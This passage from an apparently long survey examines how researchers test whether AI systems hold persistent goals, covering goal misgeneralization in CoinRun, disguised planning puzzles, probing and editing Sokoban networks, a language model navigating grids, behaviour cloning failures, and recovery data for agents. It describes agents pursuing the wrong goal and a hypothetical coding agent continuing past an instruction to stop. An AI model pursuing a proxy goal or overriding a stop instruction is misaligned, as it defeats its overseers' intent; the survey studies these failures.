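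Success is no more reliable as evidence. With its compass removed, the large random-walk network still reached 68% of destinations that were 3 to 6 moves away. A tester who used only short rides could wrongly conclude that the network still had a sense of direction.

The compass comes close to being a persistent goal. It selects among legal moves and keeps pointing at the destination after a detour, and changing it changes where the taxi goes. But the network computes the compass from the destination at the start of the line of text, which stays in the context window for the whole ride. As with the coding agent's written instruction, the goal depends on both the network and that line, since the same weights would take the taxi somewhere else if given a different line.

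### Counting training levels

In reinforcement learning, researchers can measure training coverage simply by counting the game levels an agent practised on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than about 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended the method to 16 games and found that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels.

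An agent that gets past every pit in 100 familiar levels may therefore have learned those levels. This explanation weakens as the training set grows, but extra levels only widen coverage of the things that vary between them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Each dodged obstacle looked like a successful reroute towards the coin, but crediting the agents with the goal of getting the coin would have been a false positive. The moved-food test in the corridor had a similar result.

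Animal-AI, a simulated arena modelled on experiments in animal psychology, puts more weight on new kinds of problem. Agents have to reach food, and in some tests they must go round a barrier to get it. The organisers of a 2019 competition in this arena kept the tests secret so that entrants could not train on them. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 30 AI agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the agents did significantly worse on detours. Those agents are old now, so the scores matter less than the design. The failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent may lack the memory or spatial skill for a detour while some component still directs it towards the food, as in the taxi networks.

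### Planning puzzles in disguise

Nobody can count the plans in a commercial language model's training text, but a researcher can make a puzzle look less like anything in it. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacked blocks into a given arrangement, one block at a time. Researchers usually write it in a formal planning language that lists the permitted actions and the conditions for each. They can replace every name, such as "stack" or "on-table", with a meaningless string. The puzzle and its solutions stay the same, so a classical planner, a conventional search program, is unaffected, but a language model that recalls plans for similar-looking puzzles should do worse.

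This was the central evidence in a debate over whether language models can plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the sceptics' case. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models depend on approximate retrieval, and Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can assist a planner but cannot produce correct plans on their own. Results at the time supported the sceptics. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that ordinary language models had all done badly on a set of 600 disguised Blocksworld puzzles since the set was released.

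The same paper found a large improvement in OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, which solved 42% of the disguised set. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved more of its disguised puzzles, 53%, and 98% of its plain ones. Disguising the puzzles still nearly halved the best models' success rate, but retrieving familiar-looking plans could no longer explain everything they solved.

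Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have since run a much harder version in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks across eight types of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in the older benchmark.

| System | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
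| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The strongest model solved only 6% fewer puzzles when they were disguised, and these results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. However, a model can still recognize a familiar type of puzzle under false names. For four of the eight types, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning consistently identified the original puzzle from its structure, for example by recognizing a grid with boxes to push as Sokoban, but it never did so for the other four.

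Corrêa and colleagues point out that the model lost few tasks on the four types it never identified. By their figures, it lost seven there (from 141 solved to 134) and also seven on the four types it did identify (from 104 to 97), so identifying the puzzle gave no obvious protection against the disguise. This is only suggestive, because the types differ in difficulty.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested models on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles after replacing some or all of the names. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused a puzzle, and the extra failures came from actions that were malformed or not allowed. With 40 puzzles, the confidence intervals for the original and fully renamed versions overlap slightly.

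Renaming also leaves a puzzle's structure unchanged, and changing the structure can reveal more. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on a version of Blocksworld rewritten as an abstract problem about graphs (points joined by links). The model still found the shortest possible plans, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, whereas on the ordinary version it produced optimal plans for more than 100. They also tried a variant with two goal blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer treat the towers as independent problems. It solved about as many puzzles as before (58%), but the share with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned one efficient procedure and uses a cruder one when that doesn't fit.

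The distinction between planning and retrieving therefore looks too coarse. On Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the target towers. A model that does this probably retrieved the method from its training text, but it still has to work out the moves for a new 200-block puzzle. Something similar may be true of a coding agent that tries a mirror after a failed download, since the idea of a mirror is common knowledge but the particular command may be new.

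The puzzle results are evidence that a model can choose among means to an end, which is only part of having a persistent goal. The prompt supplies the end, as it does for the classical planner, and people don't conclude that the planner wants to stack blocks.

### Holding out kinds of blockage

The usual test, accuracy on randomly held-out data, is a poor guide to whether a network can reroute. The shortest-path taxi network scored 99% on pairs of places that were new to it, yet one forced turn would usually make it fail. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) similarly reports that a language model fine-tuned on planning puzzles was nearly perfect on held-out puzzles of the same kind, and treats this result as the starting point for investigating whether the model has learned the puzzle's rules.

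A better design holds out whole kinds of closure from training. Suppose a researcher trains a taxi network on rides that include closures, with a marker in the record whenever the taxi meets one. The closures might be single blocked streets, avenues blocked for ten intersections, dead ends that force the taxi to turn back, and one-way streets that have reversed direction. The researcher trains on three of these kinds, tests on the fourth, and repeats the experiment with a different kind left out each time. Success on the missing kind is much harder to explain by similar examples in the training data than success on new examples of a trained kind.

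Deciding what counts as a separate kind of obstacle takes judgement. The network may treat a blocked avenue as ten blocked streets in a row, in which case the training data already covered it. It helps to include at least one kind that a simple local rule can't handle, such as a dead end where the only way out leads away from the destination.

The researcher should also report how close each test case is to the training data. The taxi reanalysis by Beckmann and colleagues has a workable method. They recorded how many moves the taxi had made and how many it still needed at each point, and compared how often each combination occurred in training and in testing. In rides like the training rides, only 0.1% of positions were at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 to go. In a test with distant destinations and no forced moves, such positions made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57%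 of the illegal moves, which a single average success rate would not have shown.

They also used the average log-probability that the network assigned to the route so far, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar routes. This measure doesn't require access to the training data, so it would suit some language models, but it relies on the network's own estimate of what is unusual. A tester who can't see these probabilities can still report whether the tasks are newly written, how much larger they are than published ones, and whether the puzzle's name appears in the model's written reasoning.

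The results would also be easier to interpret if the networks being compared had the same size and the same amount of training, unlike the taxi networks, and if researchers counted different kinds of failure separately. In 10,000 rides with 75% adversarial detours, the random-walk network reached the destination in 64%, made an illegal move in 26% and stopped at the wrong place in 11%. An illegal move usually means that the network is no longer tracking the taxi's position correctly, so it is weak evidence about what the network was heading for.

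If success stays level as the test cases move away from the training data, coverage is a poor explanation, but the network may still be following a local rule that happens to work everywhere. Changing the destination halfway through a ride, without changing the record of moves, would test for such a rule, as moving the food did in the corridor.

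## Probes and interventions inside planning networks

Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi network's compass by reading its activations, then changed the compass to show that the network used it. Either step can give misleading results. Other researchers have applied both steps to networks that play a puzzle game, and have tried them on a language model that moves through a maze.

### Training a probe

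*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate simulator for trying out moves in advance. It has a memory that carries over from one move to the next.

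To test whether that memory contained a plan, Bush and colleagues chose two variables that a plan might consist of. For every square, one variable gives the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers let each level play out and then labelled the earlier positions with what had happened.

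The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. A probe takes those 32 numbers, g, and computes a score for each possible value k:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Each w_k is a list of 32 weights, and the probe's answer is the value with the highest score. The researchers fitted the weights to the labels using positions from 3,000 games, then tested the probe on 1,000 games on other levels.

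A probe can score well by computing the answer itself. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues kept their probes small (160 parameters, or 32 weights for each of five values) and trained similar probes on the raw board for comparison. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better, so the activations contained information about future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

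### Why a decodable variable may not be used

A network's activations can contain information that the network never uses. For example, if they encode the route of every box, a probe may be able to predict from them which box will move next, even if that fact plays no part in the network's later computation. To test whether the network uses a variable, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, continue running the network, and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

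Bush and colleagues made this edit by adding the probe's own weights for the desired value to the 32 numbers for a square, which raises that value's score. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more controlled version on a network of the same design. For activations h and probe weights p, their edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

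This is the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

A failed edit is hard to interpret. If α is too low, the behaviour may not change even though the network uses the variable, and if α is too high, the network may act at random. The network may also hold the same information in places that the edit didn't touch.

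### Forcing the network onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the player could take either route to reach the boxes, and in others, the player could push one box to its target along either route. Without any edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" into the activations for the squares on the short route, and wrote a direction into the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

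| Layer edited | Player's route switched | Same, random vector | Box's route switched | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This intervention is close to a varying-means test run inside the network. The short route stayed open on the board and was marked as unused only in the activations, but the network took the long route and finished the level. The researchers specified only the first step of that route, and the network supplied the rest.

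The control results call for some caution because the five random vectors had very different effects on the player's route. In layers 2 and 3, at least one of them must have changed the route in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the network may be enough to move the player from the short route to the only other one. The cleanest result is therefore the one for boxes in layer 3, at 81% against 4%. The 200 levels of each type were also 25 designs in eight orientations each, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

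### Only one strongly causal probe on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran their edits on difficult standard levels, which a player cannot solve by greedily pushing each box to the nearest target. They tested four probes. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe reads its variable, out of 100. The average effect is the share of edits after which the network acted in line with the edit. For the best-case figure, they tried all the alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked.

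| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box reads its variable slightly better than the probe for the player's direction, but edits made with it almost never change what happens. Someone who looked only at the F1 scores would probably be wrong to conclude that the network relies on a "next box" variable.

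The average for box directions is lower than the best case partly because the network often failed to follow edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. But the best case is a lenient measure because each edit gets three chances.

Bush and colleagues could switch the player's route at least 90% of the time, compared with 7.1% here, but the tests were quite different. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step, along a whole route, in levels with two clear alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in crowded puzzles where the box plan largely determines where the player must go. In a simple level with two equally good paths, their edits to the player's direction determined which one the network took. They conclude that the network gives priority to the box plan and uses the player's direction as secondary guidance, which fits both sets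 of results.

### Planning during play or stored responses

The Sokoban networks gain from extra time on the same board. When Bush and colleagues made theirs stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan that the probes decoded predicted the network's later behaviour more accurately. A network that had merely memorised a good move for each board would gain nothing from the extra time.

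They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no waiting time when the corridor had length 2, two steps for length 10, and three for length 14. It is hard to see why a network retrieving a stored move would need more time for a longer corridor. During the wait, the decoded plans grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the network dropped the bad first push once the plans reached the entrance.

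Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network often creates this waiting time by walking in a circle, mostly near the start of a level. The decoded plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. A tester who saw only the moves could easily mistake the circles for aimless wandering.

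Training coverage is a weak explanation for these results, though it still matters. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 levels, all with the same grid size. They then replaced its output stage, which only accepted that size, with one built from probes. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it waited. The network can therefore find routes on boards larger than any it saw in training, but this ability is limited.

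The two groups, which share an author, disagree about how the network forms a route. Bush and colleagues describe a parallel search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they point to cases where the decoded plan starts down an impossible route and then changes. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, estimating how good each is, and choosing the best. They looked for a stored estimate of plan quality and did not find one, so they conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in that sense. The dispute matters little here because both groups agree that the network forms a route while it plays and that the route drives its moves.

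### A language model in a maze

Language models are harder to study this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in grids with one goal square. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and chose one of four moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no walls to full mazes. For each combination of size and layout, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

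On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Obstacles had a larger effect, reducing this share from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against one simple false positive, in which the model habitually heads for a particular corner.

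When Arghal and colleagues blocked the way with a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But it still picked up the key in 17% of runs after they removed the door, which made the key useless. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association may explain part of its success with the locked door, and a tester who used only the locked door would attribute all of that success to pursuit of the goal.

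They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. Given a square's coordinates, a small neural network classified the square as a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty with about 70% accuracy. On 11 by 11 grids, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry but roughly right. The most likely positions they gave for the goal and the model were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

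On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on these blurry decoded maps. This is suggestive at best, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves will be right by chance on a map with the goal slightly out of place. Across all moves, the real grid also predicted the model's choices better than the decoded maps did.

To look for plans, the researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not guess later moves from its own earlier ones. They compared activations from before and after the model's written reasoning:

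- **Next move:** the best decoder got it right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.
- **Next five moves or more:** activations from before the reasoning did better. The decoder got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time and all of the next seven 3.8% of the time.

Map accuracy also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the broad layout of the grid and a longer plan towards representing the next action. The evidence for longer plans is weak. A decoder that had learned only that real routes often run straight and seldom double back would also beat random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time.

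They also attempted the causal check by copying activations into the original run from a run where the goal or the model was in a different position, then looking for a change in the chosen move. Copying one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once always changed it, but only when they copied at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Copying every layer at the grid's text is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. So although probes can decode maps and plans from this model's activations, nobody has shown that the model uses those particular activations.

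### Computing a route and keeping a goal

The edits in the Sokoban studies changed how the boxes reached the targets, but none changed the goal, and the board showed the targets at every move. This is strong evidence that the networks compute routes to a goal, but it doesn't show whether they would keep that goal if the board stopped showing the targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, which computes each move from the current board alone. A probe could read its planned box directions about as well as those of the network with memory (an F1 score of 84.5, though on easier levels). If a wall blocked its route, it could compute a new one from the changed board, so it might well pass a varying-means test even though its activations don't persist between moves.

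The network with memory often behaves in the same way. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to steer it for four steps, and when they stopped, it dropped the imposed plan and took a shorter path. The target was still on the board, which is enough to explain why the network returned to it after the edits, although the return looks like persistence. No instruction tells these networks to put boxes on targets, so that behavior must come from the weights. But a persistent goal requires a component that would make the network pursue something else if it were altered, and neither group found one.

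When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the network's planned route partway through a level, the network formed a new plan in all five of their published examples. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it kept to the old plan in two of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

Researchers could test for a lasting goal by erasing the targets from the board once a plan has formed and adding a wall across the planned route. A network that only remembers its route should get stuck. If the network finds a new way to where the target used to be, something in its memory must hold the target's position, and editing that memory should send the box elsewhere. The network without memory would be a useful control because it should fail.

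The maze experiments cannot answer this question either, because the prompt included the objective and the whole grid before every move. A probe that finds the goal's position in the activations is therefore recovering information the model was just given. Arghal and colleagues tried a version in which fog hid distant squares, but left it for future work because the models, including the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends. Even this version would have kept the goal in the prompt once the model found it, because squares the model had seen stayed visible for the rest of the run.

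## Policies trained to copy goal-seeking demonstrators

Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks learned by predicting the next move in recorded rides. Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning, and its simplest form behaviour cloning. They record what a demonstrator (a person or a program) does in each situation, then train a network to do the same. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) write the training objective in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* as

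$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

Here o_i is the network's input at recorded moment i, a_i is the demonstrator's action, and π_θ is the network with weights θ. The sum is largest when the network gives high probability to every recorded action. Pretraining a language model has the same form, with the next piece of text as the action.

The formula doesn't refer to the demonstrator's goal. Suppose a demonstrator who wants to get into a building finds the front door locked and walks round to the back. The recording then contains the situation "front door locked" and the action "walk to the back". Training makes that action more probable, as it does for every recorded action, so the clone will go round to the back too. The training example would be the same if the demonstrator had been a caretaker checking that all the doors were locked.

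### Retries learned from play

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) describes policies that copied people's retries. The experiments used a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. For one set of policies, people demonstrated 18 tasks 100 times each. For another, people operated the arm for about seven hours, doing whatever interested them. The researchers cut this play into short windows and trained a policy to reproduce the actions in each, given the current situation and the situation at the end of the window. Although this policy takes the end situation as an input, its loss measures only how well it reproduces the person's actions.

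The best play-trained policy completed 85.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 70.3% for 18 policies that each specialised in one task. Play-trained policies also tried again after a failed attempt, unlike policies trained only on expert demonstrations, although the evidence for this is qualitative. Lynch and colleagues found that play-trained policies performed better when starting positions changed. They attribute this to the wider coverage of play, which included 4.2 times as many kinds of interaction as the demonstrations did in the same time.

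Coverage may not fully explain the retries. The play-trained policies, unlike the specialists, also received the desired end state as an input. The best policy used the current situation and that end state to choose a new plan about once a second. If the gripper misses the block, the next plan starts from there with the same end state, so the arm can retry without storing anything about the failure.

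### Persistence with the wrong cause

A cloned policy can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but when it drives the car itself, it brakes only if the light is already on.

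De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower.

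Wang and colleagues found that a driving policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But it covered about half the distance and needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other policy.

Wen and colleagues call the most common form of this error the copycat problem. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and then pulling away. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the switch from brake to throttle. On a 100-step recording, the policy would be 99% accurate, but a car it controlled would never leave the light.

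One study tested whether clones repeat themselves more than their demonstrators do in six simulated control tasks. It trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it, since repetitive actions should be easier to predict. The clones' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. For the simulated humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn less reward. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started running.

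Real driving data has the same flaw, because a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call the result the inertia problem. Their demonstrator was a program that planned routes with a standard search algorithm and had the exact positions of every car and pedestrian. Their clones received only a camera image, the car's speed and commands such as "turn left".

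"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car sat still for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In an unfamiliar town and weather, adding speed prediction raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

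These clones persist in nearly the opposite way to Romeo, because a copycat policy keeps repeating the same action whether or not it serves the goal. The two kinds of persistence can still look alike. A cloned car that waits through a long red light seems to be obeying the light, and a tester can't tell that it isn't until the light turns green and the car stays still.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy was to intervene. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, ran it with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On two simple tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the inputs that really drove the expert's actions. The reward in this procedure is a measure of the end, which the cloning loss had left out.

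### A chess network without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on the judgements of Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position of 10 million human games, producing 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. During play, a short program ran the network on each legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

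This system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at the setting that produced the training data. Memorised positions cannot explain its puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training set.

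Stockfish did its searching before training, so this play does not show that the network runs a similar search. The network may still look ahead in some way as it computes. With the number of parameters held fixed, 8-layer networks solved 79.5% of a smaller puzzle set and 2-layer networks solved 54.7%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may have room for longer step-by-step computations.

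The goal of winning lies partly outside the weights. The network is trained to predict chances of winning, so its loss, unlike the cloning loss, does refer to that goal. But the short program chooses the move with the highest prediction. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the system would use the same weights to choose the moves it rated least likely to win. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a true clone, which directly predicts Stockfish's best move and has no equivalent setting to reverse. A small version solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a value-predicting network of the same size. Most of that gap seems to come from the value-predicting network having far more training examples.

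There is also direct evidence that the network lacks a lasting plan. It receives only the current position, and several winning moves often get the same top score. It sometimes switched between ways to win without ever finishing the game, and drew or even lost. As a workaround, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the system's game results may partly reflect Stockfish's help. It is fair to say that the system selects good means to a win, but crediting it with a plan that it carries from move to move would be a false positive.

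A network can also learn to copy its own search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from the Leela Chess Zero project, which learned by playing itself using a tree search. Without the search, the network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

### When the demonstrator never met the blockage

A clone's small mistakes take it into situations that a competent demonstrator rarely enters, where it has little to copy and makes more mistakes. In a run of 100 steps, a clone that makes a mistake on 1% of steps spends about 1 step off course if it recovers at once, but 37 on average if it never recovers. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) reports this compounding in a cloned vehicle that had not learned recovery behaviour. The shortest-path taxi network failed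 on detours for the same reason.

The demonstrators in these cases had a destination and could have found a way back if they had strayed, but nothing required them to do so. One remedy, DAgger, is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the clone gets into. Codevilla and colleagues instead added noise to the demonstrator's steering and pedals so that the recordings included more varied situations.

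A clone might also get round a new blockage by joining parts of different demonstrations. Suppose one person walks from A through B to C, and another from D through B to E. No recording starts at A and ends at E, so a clone that receives its destination as an input has no training example of what to do at A when the destination is E. Whether it reaches B depends on how the network generalises. If it does, the second recording shows the way from B to E.

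The evidence on joining is suggestive. Lynch and colleagues trained a policy on short random windows of play, and it then completed specified tasks without any examples labelled as those tasks. But people may well have done similar things during seven hours of play at the same desk. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) summarises other researchers' finding that a network trained to predict moves in a large collection of games played better than any individual player in it. The network apparently did this by averaging out players' mistakes and combining their strengths. So a cloned agent that does better than its demonstrators is not necessarily pursuing the end for itself.

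### Recorded recoveries in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents now deliberately add recoveries from mistakes to the training data. Early methods kept only successful runs. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025), which used GPT-4 to demonstrate tasks for a small Llama model, keeping only successful runs left 65% of subtasks without a demonstration. GPT-4's failed runs also contained useful steps, including recoveries, so the researchers added those steps to the training data.

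*GeoDisaster* (2026), a project on agents that analyse disasters from geographic data, argues that successful runs often contain errors that later steps made up for. Copying these runs teaches an agent to tolerate errors, which works less well when conditions change. The researchers replaced each erroneous action with a checked recovery action.

*PALADIN* (2025) puts extra weight on recoveries in the loss itself:

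$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term is the ordinary copying loss. The second, weighted by λ, is the same loss computed only on the text of recovery steps. When a tool fails during use, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery action stored with it. A recovery chosen this way is very close to an entry in Ned Block's lookup table.

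Two projects from October 2026 produce large numbers of recoveries from errors. In *ReTerm* (2026), a small model attempts tasks in a computer terminal, and a stronger model takes over from the points where it failed, following a detailed recovery procedure. The researchers kept about 10,000 of these recoveries for training but cut the procedure from the text, leaving only a minimal prompt. In *Agent-Reflex* (2026), the agent itself continues from its error with a corrective hint, which the developers then delete from the record. An agent trained this way may diagnose its own mistake with no visible prompting, because the developers did the prompting when they made the data.

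*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through several applications. The researchers trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5 on 8,577 checked recoveries and started it and the original model from the same failed states. Training raised error recognition by 13.4 to 16.5 percentage points, and the improvement carried over to failures produced by other agents. Full recovery remained difficult when the agent took over late. A control copy of the model, trained on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows, separates the effect of seeing recoveries from the effect of extra practice. But both copies learn by imitation, so the comparison cannot show whether the agent is copying recoveries or recovering in order to reach a goal.

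### Separating copied recovery from goal-based recovery

A network trained only to copy can still contain something close to a goal, such as the taxi networks' compass. What a tester wants to know is whether the clone's recoveries depend on something like that compass or on stored responses to particular obstacles. Two changes help to answer this, and both require access to the demonstrations:

- **New blockages:** obstacles from which no demonstrator recovered.
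- **New ends:** outcomes that no demonstrator sought.

In Lynch and colleagues' playroom, a researcher could remove every window of play in which the block ends up in the drawer, retrain the policy, and ask for that outcome. The researcher could then obstruct the drawer with an object that nobody moved during play. A policy that only replays familiar recoveries should move the block in familiar ways or keep pulling on the drawer. If the policy instead moves the object and then puts the block in the drawer, it has selected a means absent from the demonstrations to achieve an end that no demonstrator sought.

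Mészáros and colleagues came close to making the second change when they had a cloned chess network play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. No demonstrator had pursued that goal, yet the network won some games as Black against weakened versions of a chess engine. The paper reports 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results by opponent imply 45 wins as Black and 76 for both colours combined. The network still finished last in the tournament.

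Those wins are weak evidence that the network adapted to the new goal. Its only input is the position, which doesn't show that the goal has changed, and capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess. A better test would use a network that takes the goal as an input and a variant in which habits from ordinary chess hurt, such as one where a player wins by losing every piece.

A clone that fails to get around an obstacle may only lack the skill, as with the Animal-AI detours. Success is harder to interpret if the demonstrators habitually tried something else when blocked, because the clone could apply that habit to an obstacle none of them ever met. Giving the clone a new goal is a better check on that habit, particularly if reaching the goal means giving up early. For example, a coding agent that copies programmers' persistence might keep looking for another mirror even when its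 task is to report the first failed download and stop.

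## Language models that play persistent characters

A driving policy trained by imitation learns from drivers who all want to reach a destination safely. A language model's pretraining text comes from people who want millions of different things, and the text often gives little clue to who they are. To predict this text well, the model has to infer from the first few lines what sort of person is writing, as well as imitate that person. For example, a determined engineer and a bored student will write different things after a failed download.

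### From predicting text to producing characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one anonymous author, and trained a small network to predict them.

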